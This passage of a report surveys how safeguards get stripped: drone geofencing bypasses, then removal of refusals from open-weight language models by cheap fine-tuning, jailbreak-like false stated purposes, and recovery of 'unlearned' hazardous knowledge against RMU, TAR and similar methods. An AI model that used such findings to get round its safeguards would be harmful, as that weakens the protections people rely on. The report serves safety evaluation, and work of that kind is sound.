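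By 2022, removing the limits took hardly any skill. Fox News' *Lawmakers concerned about Chinese drones in restricted spaces around Capitol* reported that a government contractor had told Politico that online videos could "walk your grandparents through" it. Politico's sources also counted more than 100 drone incursions into Washington's restricted airspace in 45 days, but DroneDJ objected that the sources gave no times or places. The contractor assumed that people had modified every DJI drone seen there, which would be true only if the geofencing never failed for any other reason.

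The case at Vandenberg Space Force Base in California is much better documented. On 30 November 2024, a few hours after a spy satellite launch, a man flew a drone over the base and photographed it. The drone was a DJI Mavic 2, according to cUAS Hub's account of court papers. It flew for nearly an hour and climbed to almost a mile, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Northern California Man Arrested for Allegedly Flying Drone Over and Photographing Vandenberg* (2024).

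The pilot told federal agents that he had bought software online that let the drone fly higher and enter no-fly zones, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Chinese citizen allegedly photographed Vandenberg base with drone* (2024). DJI had designed its limits to prevent accidents, but he had looked up the base's drone rules a month earlier. The base's equipment detected the drone, and security staff found him in a nearby park with it under his jacket. He pleaded guilty in March 2025 and received a four-month sentence, according to Brading's *Chinese national sentenced following drone flight during restricted launch*.

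On 13 January 2025, six weeks after the flight, DJI itself began removing the barrier for American owners. Those who updated their flight app got warnings in DJI's former no-fly zones but could still fly there. DJI had begun making the same change in Britain and parts of the European Union a year earlier.

DJI argued that regulators hold the pilot responsible, and that drones in the United States now have to broadcast an identity signal, Remote ID, which works like a number plate. It also said the old system had delayed legitimate users, because a pilot with instant approval from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) could still have to wait for DJI to review an application by hand, even when lives were at stake. DJI did not list removal by third parties among its reasons. It reported "no evidence of increased risk" from the European change, but gave no figures.

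According to IDGA, Brendan Schulman, who used to run policy at DJI, thought the change could have an enormous effect, especially on pilots who know little about airspace rules. Forbes describes one such pilot, a hobbyist who flew a DJI drone through Washington's protected airspace to film scenery and called it "an honest mistake". Remote ID would probably not make enforcement much easier, according to Commercial UAV News, because some of the technology is limited and many owners of older drones probably do not comply.

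The timing also looked bad because, days before the announcement, a DJI drone had hit and damaged an aircraft fighting the Los Angeles fires. But Moore points out in *DJI replaces geofences with advisories* that geofencing might not have prevented the collision, because the aircraft seems to have been outside the temporary no-fly areas at the time.

### Why some limits were easier to remove

People removed the limits on both Flipper's firmware, which is open source, and DJI's drones, whose firmware is not. Openness mainly affected the price and quality of the modifications owners could get. The Unleashed firmware for Flipper is free, and anyone can read its code to see what it does. DJI owners bought modifications from strangers or followed videos, and were less able to tell what else they were installing.

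The hardware had more effect on whether a restriction lasted. A Flipper Zero's radio can physically transmit on forbidden frequencies, and a drone can physically fly over an airport. Both makers relied on software to block these abilities, so different software was enough to restore them. However, no firmware fork can give the Flipper Zero the extra radios of a relay kit. A maker who wants an omission to last should therefore consider leaving out the part as well as the code that uses it, although legitimate users then lose everything else the part could do.

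An active community helps most in adding missing features when there is a lot of work but it isn't especially difficult. There are dozens of rolling-code systems, and the volunteers behind Unleashed have added support for them one at a time. Rapid7 publicly asked Metasploit's active community for automatic targeting, but three weeks later users were still entering the target details by hand. Automating this was difficult because the attack depended on how Windows arranges its memory, which differs between versions and between physical and virtual machines.

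Writing the BlueKeep attack took even rarer skills. Nearly four months passed between Microsoft's fix and Rapid7's public module, and criminals were using the module within seven weeks. If Rapid7 had meant the missing feature as a safeguard, it would have been a poor choice, because the company supplied the part that took expertise and left out a part that attackers could make up for with patience. For the car remotes, the hardest things to get were the manufacturers' secret keys. Once those keys had leaked, ordinary programmers could do the rest, and Flipper Devices could not make the keys secret again by leaving features out of its own firmware.

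The examples above involve people who wanted the missing ability. DJI's limits may still have prevented many accidental flights, even when any determined person could remove them, because a pilot who has never heard of a no-fly zone will not buy software to get around it. Since January 2025, American pilots who have installed the update have received only a warning, which they can ignore. The man at Vandenberg got past the stronger limits while they were still in force.

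## Refusals in open-weight models and their removal by fine-tuning

Refusal training teaches a language model when to withhold dangerous knowledge from pretraining, but does not remove that knowledge. Similarly, a DJI drone whose software blocks flights over airports is still physically able to make them.

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on its open-weight models of that year, describes how the company trained them to answer safely. Meta trained the models on examples of safe answers and rewarded them for giving such answers. It also added a reminder to be safe and responsible to prompts, then trained the models to answer the same way without the reminder.

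Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, tested whether models keep hazardous knowledge after refusal training. They gave WMDP, the multiple-choice test of such knowledge, to Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models before and after removing their refusals. Models rarely refuse WMDP's questions, which are harmless in themselves. The researchers also read each answer from the probabilities the model assigned to the four options, so a refusal could not hide it. The scores hardly changed. If refusal training had erased the knowledge, the original models would have scored much worse.

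### The 2023 studies

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, tested two models on 330 requests that Meta's or OpenAI's rules prohibit and had GPT-4 grade how harmful the answers were. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat gave answers with the most harmful grade to 0.3% of the requests. After a little fine-tuning, that rose to 80%. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, it rose from 1.8% to about 90%. GPT-3.5 Turbo's weights were closed, but OpenAI sold a service for fine-tuning it, and less than $0.20 of training was enough.

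The same researchers also trained both models on ordinary, harmless material, as a business adapting a chatbot might. Harmful answers rose from 0.3% to 16% for Llama 2-Chat and from 5.5% to 32% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-3.5 Turbo started higher because its requests came with different instructions. A school could weaken a tutoring chatbot's refusals this way without noticing, whereas people who put the encryption back into Bones did so deliberately.

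In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) spent less than $200 fine-tuning the largest Llama 2-Chat model, which has 70 billion parameters. The share of 783 harmful requests that it refused fell from 95% to 0.6%. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, went from 0.62 to 0.63, so its general ability seemed intact.

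In *BadLlama*, an overlapping team (Gade, Lermen and colleagues, 2023) also spent under $200, this time on the 13-billion-parameter version. On a different set of requests, refusals fell from 99% to 2%, and the model did slightly worse on most general tests. Because a model may agree to help and then write something useless, Gade and colleagues also had a person rate the answers, which averaged between moderately and very helpful.

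According to Gade and colleagues, Meta had hired more than 350 people for one part of the safety training alone. They estimated that the computing for pretraining the 13-billion-parameter model cost about $553,000, at least 2,700 times what they spent removing its refusals. Neither team released its modified weights or its exact method.

The price soon fell further. *Badllama 3* (2024) reports removing the refusals of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. It says such a job took hundreds of hours of processor time in 2022 and tens of hours in 2023. When the price is only a few dollars, the restoration cost *R* is almost entirely the skill required.

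### Newer and hardened models

Researchers have since proposed dozens of safeguards meant to survive tampering. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, including five versions of Llama 3 that other researchers had hardened. They tried nine kinds of tampering and scored the models' answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on how fully the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. They were able to get every model, including the hardened ones, to score above 0.74 while losing at most 10% of its score on a general knowledge test.

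Without the limit on lost ability, some models complied readily but had become too weak to help much. Dombrowski and colleagues found milder damage. Their original models typically complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests, and the modified ones with up to 95%. But further training usually lowered scores on harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller losses in larger models. Editing the weights directly did little damage.

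This loss of quality did not show up in the multiple-choice scores. Lermen and colleagues had relied on such tests to show that their model's general ability was unchanged, so they may have missed some damage.

There is less evidence about the largest models. *Guardrails Under Test*, a July 2026 article, describes a trial in which the organisation Tech Against Terrorism put requests for help with terrorism to 27 models. Two were versions without refusals, and they complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. The article also reports that someone has removed refusals from Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. At that scale, however, the process is uncertain and often makes the model worse. In July, it was not publicly known whether removing refusals would work on the newest large models.

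### Exposing an ability and adding one

Removing a model's refusals exposes abilities it already has. This is easy to confuse with teaching it new ones, but a model that complies with every request can still get the answers wrong. Carleo, Liguori and colleagues (2026) separated the two effects in *Willing but Unable*, using a programming task. They asked three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight model for writing code, to put a well-known security flaw into safe programs. Their purpose was legitimate, since examples of flawed code help train software that detects flaws. They then edited the weights to remove the refusals and asked again.

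| Model size | Refused before the edit | Succeeded after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | almost never | 25–48% |
| 7 billion parameters | 5% or 73%, depending on the set of programs | 89–90% |
| 14 billion parameters | 100% | 88–97% |

The smallest model had hardly ever refused, even before its refusals were removed, but it was bad at the task both before and after. A safety test that counted only refusals would have ranked it as the most dangerous of the three. The study was preliminary and covered one flaw in one programming language, but the gap between the smallest model and the other two is large.

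Dombrowski and colleagues combine willingness and knowledge in one rough measure:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

Accuracy is the model's WMDP score, and compliance is the share of dangerous requests it answers. Accuracy on the biology questions rises from about 55% for the smallest Llama 3 model, with 1 billion parameters, to about 85% for the largest, with 405 billion. If removing refusals raised compliance from 5% to 95% in both models, accuracy multiplied by compliance would rise from 0.03 to 0.52 for the small model and from 0.04 to 0.81 for the large one. The two models look almost equally safe before refusals are removed, so testing only the version the developer releases would miss most of the difference between them.

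WMDP questions have four options, so a model that knew nothing, guessed at random and never refused would still score 0.25 on this measure. The measure's inventors also warn that scores may be too high, because a model may be worse at answering truly dangerous questions than the harmless ones in WMDP.

Adding an ability is closer to what Young did for Bones. The trainer has to find or write the missing material and then check that the model has learned it, which takes knowledge of the dangerous subject as well as skill in training models. Someone who wanted to misuse the model and already had that knowledge would need its help less.

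### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous an outsider could make it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker with technical expertise, good training software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. This attacker could not afford to build such a model from scratch, but could download it and train it much further.

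The researchers made one version that no longer refused, and others with further training in biology or cybersecurity. The version without refusals shows roughly how much of any gain came from removing refusals alone. The biology training also improved the model's use of a web browser. The cybersecurity training used problems from hacking contests, in which players break into deliberately flawed programs.

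OpenAI compared the results with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with its own closed model, o3. For biology it used a version of o3 without refusals. OpenAI had already judged o3 below "High", the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat.

Further training reduced refusals to nearly 0% without loss of general ability. On OpenAI's four biology tests, the biology version beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the other three. On four outside tests from SecureBio, a non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web access. It did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

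One of OpenAI's tests asks for long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released model scored zero because it refused, while the biology version scored above OpenAI's estimate for experts. The gap between these scores doesn't measure a gain in ability, because a refusal doesn't show how well the released model could have answered. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to the loss of refusals and to web browsing, which leaves a fairly small part for new biology that the model learned, even with expert data and a large budget.

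The cybersecurity results are easier to interpret because the original model never refused those tests, so refusals were not hiding any of its ability. Further training raised its score on professional-level contest problems only slightly, within the margin of error. In simulated networks, every model failed every task unless it received hints. The models usually failed because of general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up too soon, which practice on hacking problems did not fix.

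The researchers also estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level problem to solve three-quarters of them. An attacker searching published code in private might accept that many attempts, but on a live network the failures would probably attract attention.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model had not reached High in either subject. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already matched or nearly matched gpt-oss. The study contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

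OpenAI was judging its own product, and its estimate could be wrong in either direction. The researchers used limited training data and simple tools, so a better attacker might get further. They also did not give the model the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of its pretraining data. But they did no further training on the rival open-weight models, which probably made gpt-oss look more exceptional than it was. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that any worst-case assessment of an open-weight model must include malicious fine-tuning, but that nobody yet knows how to do this rigorously.

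### What later models changed

OpenAI's case for release depended partly on which other models people could download in August 2025. In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, the successor to one of the models in OpenAI's comparison. UK AISI / CAISI, a joint team from the British and American governments' AI institutes, had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network in a 32-step exercise that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

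Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten tries and reached step 17 on average. GLM-5.2, which had been the strongest open-weight model for cybersecurity a month earlier, reached step 11, and the best American models reached step 28.5 on average. The network had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty.

In 2025, neither o3 nor the specially trained gpt-oss could complete any of OpenAI's simulated networks without hints. Less than a year later, the open-weight model Kimi K3 could sometimes complete a network attack without any special training. Its refusals had not been removed, but its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. These results are not directly comparable with OpenAI's because they come from different tests.

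In the cost model, Kimi K3 is a substitute for gpt-oss. OpenAI showed that spending a great deal on gpt-oss gave an attacker little advantage in cybersecurity, but this is less reassuring once a stronger model is free to download. Wallace and colleagues had warned that small increases in risk could add up over successive releases. The joint assessment did not cover biology, and OpenAI's biology comparison is more than a year old, so newer models may well have made it out of date.

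### Casual users and hosted models

Refusals may be worth having even if a skilled person can remove them for a few dollars. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many users have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove them, although highly motivated attackers remain a concern. For example, someone who asks about explosives on impulse may not retrain a model to get an answer.

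*Guardrails Under Test* suggests that this protection works, but unevenly. The models refused about 80% of requests about explosives, but complied with roughly two-thirds of those about topics such as operational security and planning. Compliance rose from 17% to 42% when the testers changed only the stated reason for a request, from causing harm to doing research, a lie that a user could tell without any technical skill.

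Open-weight models with their refusals intact were not consistently weaker at refusing than closed models. Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, ranked among the safest, along with Anthropic's closed model, Claude. The strongest open-weight models are too large for some people to run. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, far too many for a home computer. But a company with enough hardware could remove its refusals and sell access to the modified model, so casual users would need only an account.

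It is more disputed whether refusals work better when a model runs on the developer's own servers. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restricting open weights misses the real problem, because refusals can be removed from any model that customers can fine-tune. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) replies that removal is far cheaper, and irreversible, once the weights are public. Irreversibility is the better argument, since the point about price is doubtful given that Qi and colleagues needed less than $0.20 to undo the refusals of a hosted model.

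A developer that hosts its model can screen customers' fine-tuning data, add safety examples to it, monitor how people use the fine-tuned model and withdraw access. But OpenAI's screening in 2023 did not flag the data that Qi and colleagues used. Mixing in safety examples reduced harmful answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo from 92% to 23%, compared with 1.8% before fine-tuning. Still, Qi and colleagues told OpenAI about their findings before publishing them, and OpenAI could then change the service for every customer, whereas Meta could not change copies of Llama 2 that people had already downloaded.

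## Unlearning, and the return of knowledge thought removed

Unlearning is an attempt to remove the dangerous knowledge that refusal training leaves in a model. The developer gives the finished model a short period of further training. Repeating pretraining without the dangerous texts could also remove the knowledge, but that is usually too expensive for a large model.

### The WMDP questions

Li, Pan and colleagues spent more than $200,000 developing the test described in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), partly so that researchers could measure whether unlearning had worked. Academics and consultants wrote the questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, and the paper's published version has 3,668 of them. The writers asked about knowledge that precedes, is close to or is a component of the most dangerous facts, rather than about those facts themselves.

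At least two experts from different organisations checked each question. Lawyers also assessed the test under the US export regulations.

Li and colleagues regard a low score as more informative than a high one. A model that can't answer the questions probably lacks the knowledge to help with a weapon, while a model that can may still be unable to put the facts together. They also withheld 122 biology questions that were too sensitive to publish. A model's score on these was similar to its score on the public questions, both before and after unlearning, so the public test seems to be a fair guide to a model's knowledge of more hazardous facts.

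### How RMU works

In the same paper, Li and colleagues introduced an unlearning method called RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning). A language model reads text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each layer of the model turns the token into a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next layer. Unlike the model's weights, the activations depend on the text being read. RMU trains the model to produce useless activations when it reads about the forget domain and its usual activations when it reads anything else.

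The developer needs two collections of text. To unlearn biology, Li and colleagues used research papers related to the WMDP questions as the forget text and Wikipedia articles as the retain text. They kept an untouched copy of the original model for comparison and chose one layer for measuring activations. They also drew a random vector **u**, a list of random numbers as long as the list of activations, and kept it fixed.

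Training works by reducing a number called the loss, and RMU's loss has two parts:

forget loss = average over forget tokens of ‖*h*(*t*) − *c***u**‖²

retain loss = average over retain tokens of ‖*h*(*t*) − *h*₀(*t*)‖²

total loss = forget loss + *α* × retain loss

Here *h*(*t*) is the list of activations that the model being trained produces on token *t*, and *h*₀(*t*) is the list from the untouched copy. The double bars with the small 2 mean that we subtract one list from the other, square each difference and add up the squares. The number *c* makes the random vector large, and *α* sets how much the retain text matters.

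Suppose, with invented numbers, that the layer produced only two activations per token instead of thousands. The random target *c***u** is (30, 40), and the model produces (1, 2) for a word in a virology paper. The forget loss for that word is 29² + 38² = 2,285. For a word in an article about cooking, the original model produced (3, 1) and the model in training produces (3, 2), so the retain loss is 1. If *α* is 1,000, the total loss is 3,285. Training can lower the total by moving the virology activations towards (30, 40), but moving the cooking activations even slightly away from their original values raises it sharply.

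The developer repeats this for many small updates, which change the weights in only three layers. To make the model unlearn both biology and cybersecurity, the developer alternates the updates between the two subjects.

In an earlier version of the method, called CUT, Li and colleagues pushed the activations towards those of a novice in the subject. They later found that the direction was unimportant, which is why a random target works. The effect came from making the activations very large, which later layers can't process properly. RMU therefore disrupts the model's processing whenever the text resembles the forget text, rather than deleting individual facts.

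### Scores before and after

Li and colleagues tried RMU on three open-weight models. The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly, and guessing would give 25%. MMLU is the broad test of academic knowledge.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
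| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

Scores on hazardous knowledge fell most of the way to chance, while scores on general knowledge fell by only one or two points. Three older methods did much worse on Zephyr-7B. One lowered the biology score by only about four points and ruined the model's ability to hold a conversation. Li and colleagues did not try to unlearn chemistry, because they were less sure that the benefit would outweigh the harm to the model.

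They then looked for remaining knowledge by training a simple classifier to find the right answers in the unlearned models' activations. It did only slightly better than chance. They also ran an automated search for wording that would make Yi-34B answer a forbidden question. The search succeeded against the original model in fewer than 50 steps, but after 2,500 steps the unlearned model still produced gibberish. This was a small trial, with one question from each subject.

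But when Li and colleagues fine-tuned an unlearned model on the cybersecurity forget text, its WMDP score recovered. They stated that RMU does not reduce the risk from models whose weights are public. They designed it for developers who keep their weights private.

### Deeb and Roger's test

This recovery could mean that the model learned the subject again from the forget text, which contained the missing knowledge, or that the knowledge was in the weights all along. We can't tell which from the number of training steps unless we also know how many steps a model without the knowledge would need. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) found a way to separate the two explanations.

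They begin with a strict definition of removal. Consider whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. The answer is 1948, but if unlearning has really removed it, the weights should look the same as they would have if the answer had been 1949. In symbols,

*I*(*U*(*θ*), *Y*) = 0

where *Y* is the answer, *θ* is the trained weights, *U*(*θ*) is the weights after unlearning, and *I* is mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. Deeb and Roger couldn't calculate this directly for a language model, so they estimated it with an experiment.

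The experiment needs facts that are independent of one another. Knowing that Pac-Man came out in 1980, for example, doesn't help anyone work out that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975. Deeb and Roger made a model unlearn a set of such facts, retrained it on 628 of them, and questioned it on the other 157.

If the unlearning had removed the facts, retraining on Pac-Man would not teach the model anything about the king, and it would have to guess. But the unlearning might only have taught the model to get this kind of question wrong, in which case retraining it to answer some of the questions could undo that for all of them.

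They used three sets of facts that models learn in pretraining: dates of twentieth-century events, questions from MMLU, and questions from WMDP. Many WMDP questions overlap, so they cut about 3,260 of them down to 785. They tested RMU and two other methods, one that trains the model to assign lower probability to the forget text and one that trains it on wrong answers. Most tests used the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. The main results include only versions that lost at most 5% of their accuracy on the knowledge they were meant to keep.

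Deeb and Roger measured the result with a ratio:

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining ÷ accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

Both accuracies are on the facts that were absent from the retraining. Giving the original model the same retraining matters, because practice with the question format could improve anyone's score. For all three methods and all three sets of facts, the recovery rate was at least 88%. If the original model scored 60%, for instance, the unlearned one would score at least 53%. (The ratio is a little flattering to the attacker, since pure guessing would already give 25 ÷ 60, or 42%.)

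The retraining did not supply the recovered answers, so they must have come from the weights. The methods had mostly hidden the knowledge instead of removing it. Even when RMU was made so strong that the model's score on the knowledge it was supposed to keep fell to 25%, retraining still brought back much of what RMU was supposed to have removed.

Two further experiments support this reading. Deeb and Roger assigned random birthdays to random names, so that no birthday could be inferred from the others. A model that had never seen these birthdays was retrained on some of them and scored at most 31% on the others, so the retraining did not reveal the rest. They also built a model in which they knew birthdays were hidden, by teaching it the birthdays using only the first half of its layers and then training only the second half to conceal some of them. Its score on the concealed birthdays fell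 to 35%, and retraining on other birthdays brought it back to 83%.

The birthdays also gave the most encouraging result for unlearning. When Deeb and Roger fine-tuned a model on them and applied unlearning in the usual way, two of the three methods had recovery rates below 35%, not far above guessing. RMU's remained high. Deeb and Roger suspect that knowledge from fine-tuning is more superficial and therefore easier to remove. Researchers who test unlearning on facts they have just taught a model may thus get results that are too good. (An early draft had reported that these birthdays came back as well, until a reviewer's question revealed that some names appeared twice with different dates.)

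Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. A method that hid each fact in a different part of the model might pass, because uncovering one fact would not uncover the rest. The test is also hard to apply to skills such as programming, which don't divide into independent facts. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites several other experiments in which supposedly forgotten knowledge returned after modest further training.

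### Training a model to resist retraining

Developers can try to train a model to resist later fine-tuning that would restore the removed knowledge. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) does this with a method called TAR. The method first applies an ordinary safeguard, such as unlearning. It then repeatedly simulates an attacker fine-tuning the model, measures how much of the forbidden ability the attacker recovers, and adjusts the pre-attack weights so that the next attack recovers less.

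The method looks for weights *θ* that minimise

*λ*₁ × average of *L*(attack(*θ*)) + *λ*₂ × retain loss(*θ*)

where attack(*θ*) is the model after the simulated attack, *L* is low when the safeguard has survived, and the average covers several kinds of attack. The two *λ*s balance resistance against usefulness. The balance is necessary because a developer could get excellent tamper resistance by filling the model with random numbers, but nobody would want to use it.

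The choice of *L* mattered a great deal. When Tamirisa and colleagues rewarded the model for making the attacker's errors large, it learned to do so only for the first few steps, and the attacker then recovered quickly. Rewarding the model for remaining uncertain, with its probability spread over many possible next words, worked better. The model eventually learned to resist throughout the simulated attack.

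The researchers assumed that attackers would fine-tune the model for a limited number of steps, such as 500, and would not spend a large part of what pretraining had cost. They reported that the model resisted hundreds of steps of fine-tuning in tests against up to 26 attacks. Another version of the paper claimed resistance to 28 attacks and up to 5,000 steps.

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) checked these claims in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. The team included several of the researchers who had removed GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals in 2023. They used the TAR model its inventors had released, and the inventors' own software, to repeat three of the original attacks on its biology safeguard. The only change was to run each attack five times with different random choices.

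In the original paper, two of the attacks failed completely and the other raised the WMDP biology score to about 45%. In the repeats, the best run of every attack passed 60%, close to the model's score before TAR. The original figures were within the range of the new results, so Tamirisa and colleagues had not misreported anything. However, they had run each attack only once, and a real attacker could run it several times.

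Other small changes had similar effects. The attacks succeeded more reliably with widely used training software than with the inventors' own. An earlier TAR model had scored around 25% on WMDP, about what guessing would achieve. When Qi and colleagues changed the layout of the questions and read the model's full answers, it scored more than 45% without any retraining. The inventors' newer model no longer had this weakness, but it was too cautious about harmless biology. It also did worse on a wider range of ordinary tasks and complied with some harmful requests that the original model would have refused.

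RepNoise, a safeguard meant to stop people retraining a model to answer harmful questions, did no better. Its inventors had reported that the model still refused more than 90% of such questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 examples. When Qi and colleagues repeated the tests, the protected model sometimes became almost as harmful as an unprotected one. With both safeguards, the lost ability also came back after training on material that didn't contain it, which suggests that the safeguards hadn't removed it.

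Averages can also make a safeguard look stronger than it is. If 27 attacks fail and one succeeds completely, the average result is excellent, but anyone who knows about the successful attack will use it. Qi and colleagues recommend narrower claims, like the ratings given to safes. One common rating certifies that a safe will withstand an expert with ordinary burglary tools for 15 minutes, but doesn't cover other tools or longer attempts.

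### Moving the model further from the original

In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) tried to explain why unlearned knowledge returns so easily. They studied models that classify pictures, so they could compare an unlearned model with one retrained from scratch without the forgotten pictures. Such retraining is rarely affordable for a language model. After unlearning, the models classified about 50% of the forgotten pictures correctly. Further training on other pictures raised this to nearly 100%, but the retrained model stayed at 50%.

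How well a model resisted relearning depended on how far unlearning had moved its weights from the original ones. Two measures of this were the ordinary geometric distance between the two sets of weights and whether models on the straight line between them also worked well. Siddiqui and colleagues therefore designed methods that push the weights further away, and these resisted better than earlier ones. This may also help explain RMU's weakness, since it changes only three layers.

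*Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) describes the related idea of repeatedly blending the model's weights with random ones. Enough repetitions would make the model like one that had never been trained, so a developer would have to stop well before that point to keep it useful.

Xiao and colleagues looked at activations instead of weights. Activations vary a great deal in a few directions, which they call dominant components, and only slightly in many others, the minor components. They found that unlearning mainly changes the dominant components, and that retraining often reverses more than 90% of that change. Their theory gives the share of the change that retraining reverses in each direction as roughly

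1 − exp(−*c* σ² *T*)

where σ² measures how much the activations vary in that direction, *T* is the number of retraining steps and *c* is a constant. If *c*σ²*T* is 3 for a dominant component, retraining reverses 95% of the change. For a minor component with a hundredth of the variation, it reverses only 3%.

Their method, MCU, therefore ignores the dominant components when calculating the unlearning loss, so most of the change goes into the minor ones. They tested it with Deeb and Roger's procedure on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, which originally scored 57.6% on their selection of WMDP cybersecurity questions. RMU lowered this to 28.7%, but retraining raised it to 54.6%. The best combination, which included MCU, lowered the score to 25.9%, and retraining raised it only to 31.6%. The model's MMLU score hardly changed.

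This is a large improvement, but most of it did not come from MCU. Adding MCU alone to RMU lowered the score after retraining only from 54.6% to 53.9%. The best combination also used an older technique called CIR and a different unlearning loss. The same combination without MCU scored 37.2% after retraining.

The test is also easier than a real attack in one respect, because the retraining material does not contain the answers. Someone with a textbook could still teach the model the subject again. The inventors produced these results themselves, so we should probably wait for a team like Qi's to try the new methods.

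### Damage to harmless knowledge nearby

Overall MMLU scores fall only slightly after RMU because few of the test's 57 subjects are close to bioweapons or hacking. In those few, Li and colleagues found large drops. Yi-34B's score fell from 57% to 22% in virology, slightly below chance, and from 84% to 46% in computer security, though only from 89% to 84% in college biology. Similarly, when they made Zephyr-7B unlearn the harmless subjects of international and professional law, its score in jurisprudence, which they wanted to keep, fell from 71% to 37%.

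Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya measured this damage more directly in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (August 2026). They had GPT-5.2 write 100 "boundary" questions in biology and 100 in cybersecurity, all close to the WMDP topics but safe to answer. They also tried several ways of extracting the forgotten knowledge and recorded the highest score. The table gives their biology results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, in percent. The four methods listed below RMU train the model's output instead of steering its activations.

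| Unlearning method | WMDP, asked directly | WMDP, strongest extraction | MMLU | Boundary questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 69 | – | 60 | 100 |
| RMU | 25 | 28 | 40 | 26 |
| ELM | 33 | 49 | 54 | 48 |
| NPO | 29 | 54 | 49 | 36 |
| SimNPO | 26 | 60 | 37 | 29 |
| OrthoGrad | 27 | 62 | 54 | 38 |

RMU and SimNPO look equally successful when the models are questioned directly. Attempts to extract the hidden knowledge recovered most of it from the SimNPO model and very little from the RMU model. Diamant and colleagues correctly conclude that RMU is much more robust, but in this model it had also reduced accuracy on the boundary questions to chance and cut the MMLU score by a third. In cybersecurity, it reduced the same model's MMLU score to 23%, no better than guessing, so there was little knowledge of any kind left to extract.

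RMU did better on Zephyr-7B, where Diamant and colleagues used the version that RMU's inventors had released. The strongest extraction scored only 36% on the biology questions, and the MMLU score fell by about one point. But the boundary score fell from 98% to 47%. A developer who looked only at MMLU would miss this loss, which a microbiology student would notice at once.

The boundary questions also have weaknesses. A human expert checked the cybersecurity questions, but only AI models checked the biology ones. The questions were meant to need a specialist, yet two small models answered between 96% and 100% of them correctly before unlearning, so they may be easier than Diamant and colleagues intended. If so, the damage is more worrying, because unlearning has removed fairly basic knowledge.

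### Unlearning and untraining

Part of the difficulty is deciding what a model should forget. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, argue that researchers have been using the word "unlearning" for two different goals. The term dates from 2015, and early work was mostly about privacy. If someone asks a company to delete their data, the company may also have to remove the data's influence from any model trained on it.

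Triantafillou and colleagues call this untraining. Its aim is a model that behaves as if its developer had trained it on everything except those particular examples. They would keep the word unlearning for removing a whole subject or behaviour, of which the examples are only a sample. If *D* is all the training data, *S* is the examples the developer can point to, and *S*(full) is everything in the data on the same subject, the ideal results are:

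untraining: a model trained on *D* without *S*

unlearning: a model trained on *D* without *S*(full)

They illustrate this with a model that has learned to recognise shapes. Suppose the developer untrains two circles and a star. The model can still recognise the two circles, because the data contain many other circles, but it may fail on the star if stars are rare. If the developer instead unlearns circles and stars, the model should fail on every circle and star. In the same way, a developer could perfectly untrain fifty papers on a dangerous virus, and the model could still give detailed information about the virus that it learned from other papers.

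So a correct answer about the forget text is a failure in unlearning, but it may be acceptable in untraining. Siddiqui and colleagues' image experiments were untraining in this sense, so their success may not carry over to hazardous subjects.

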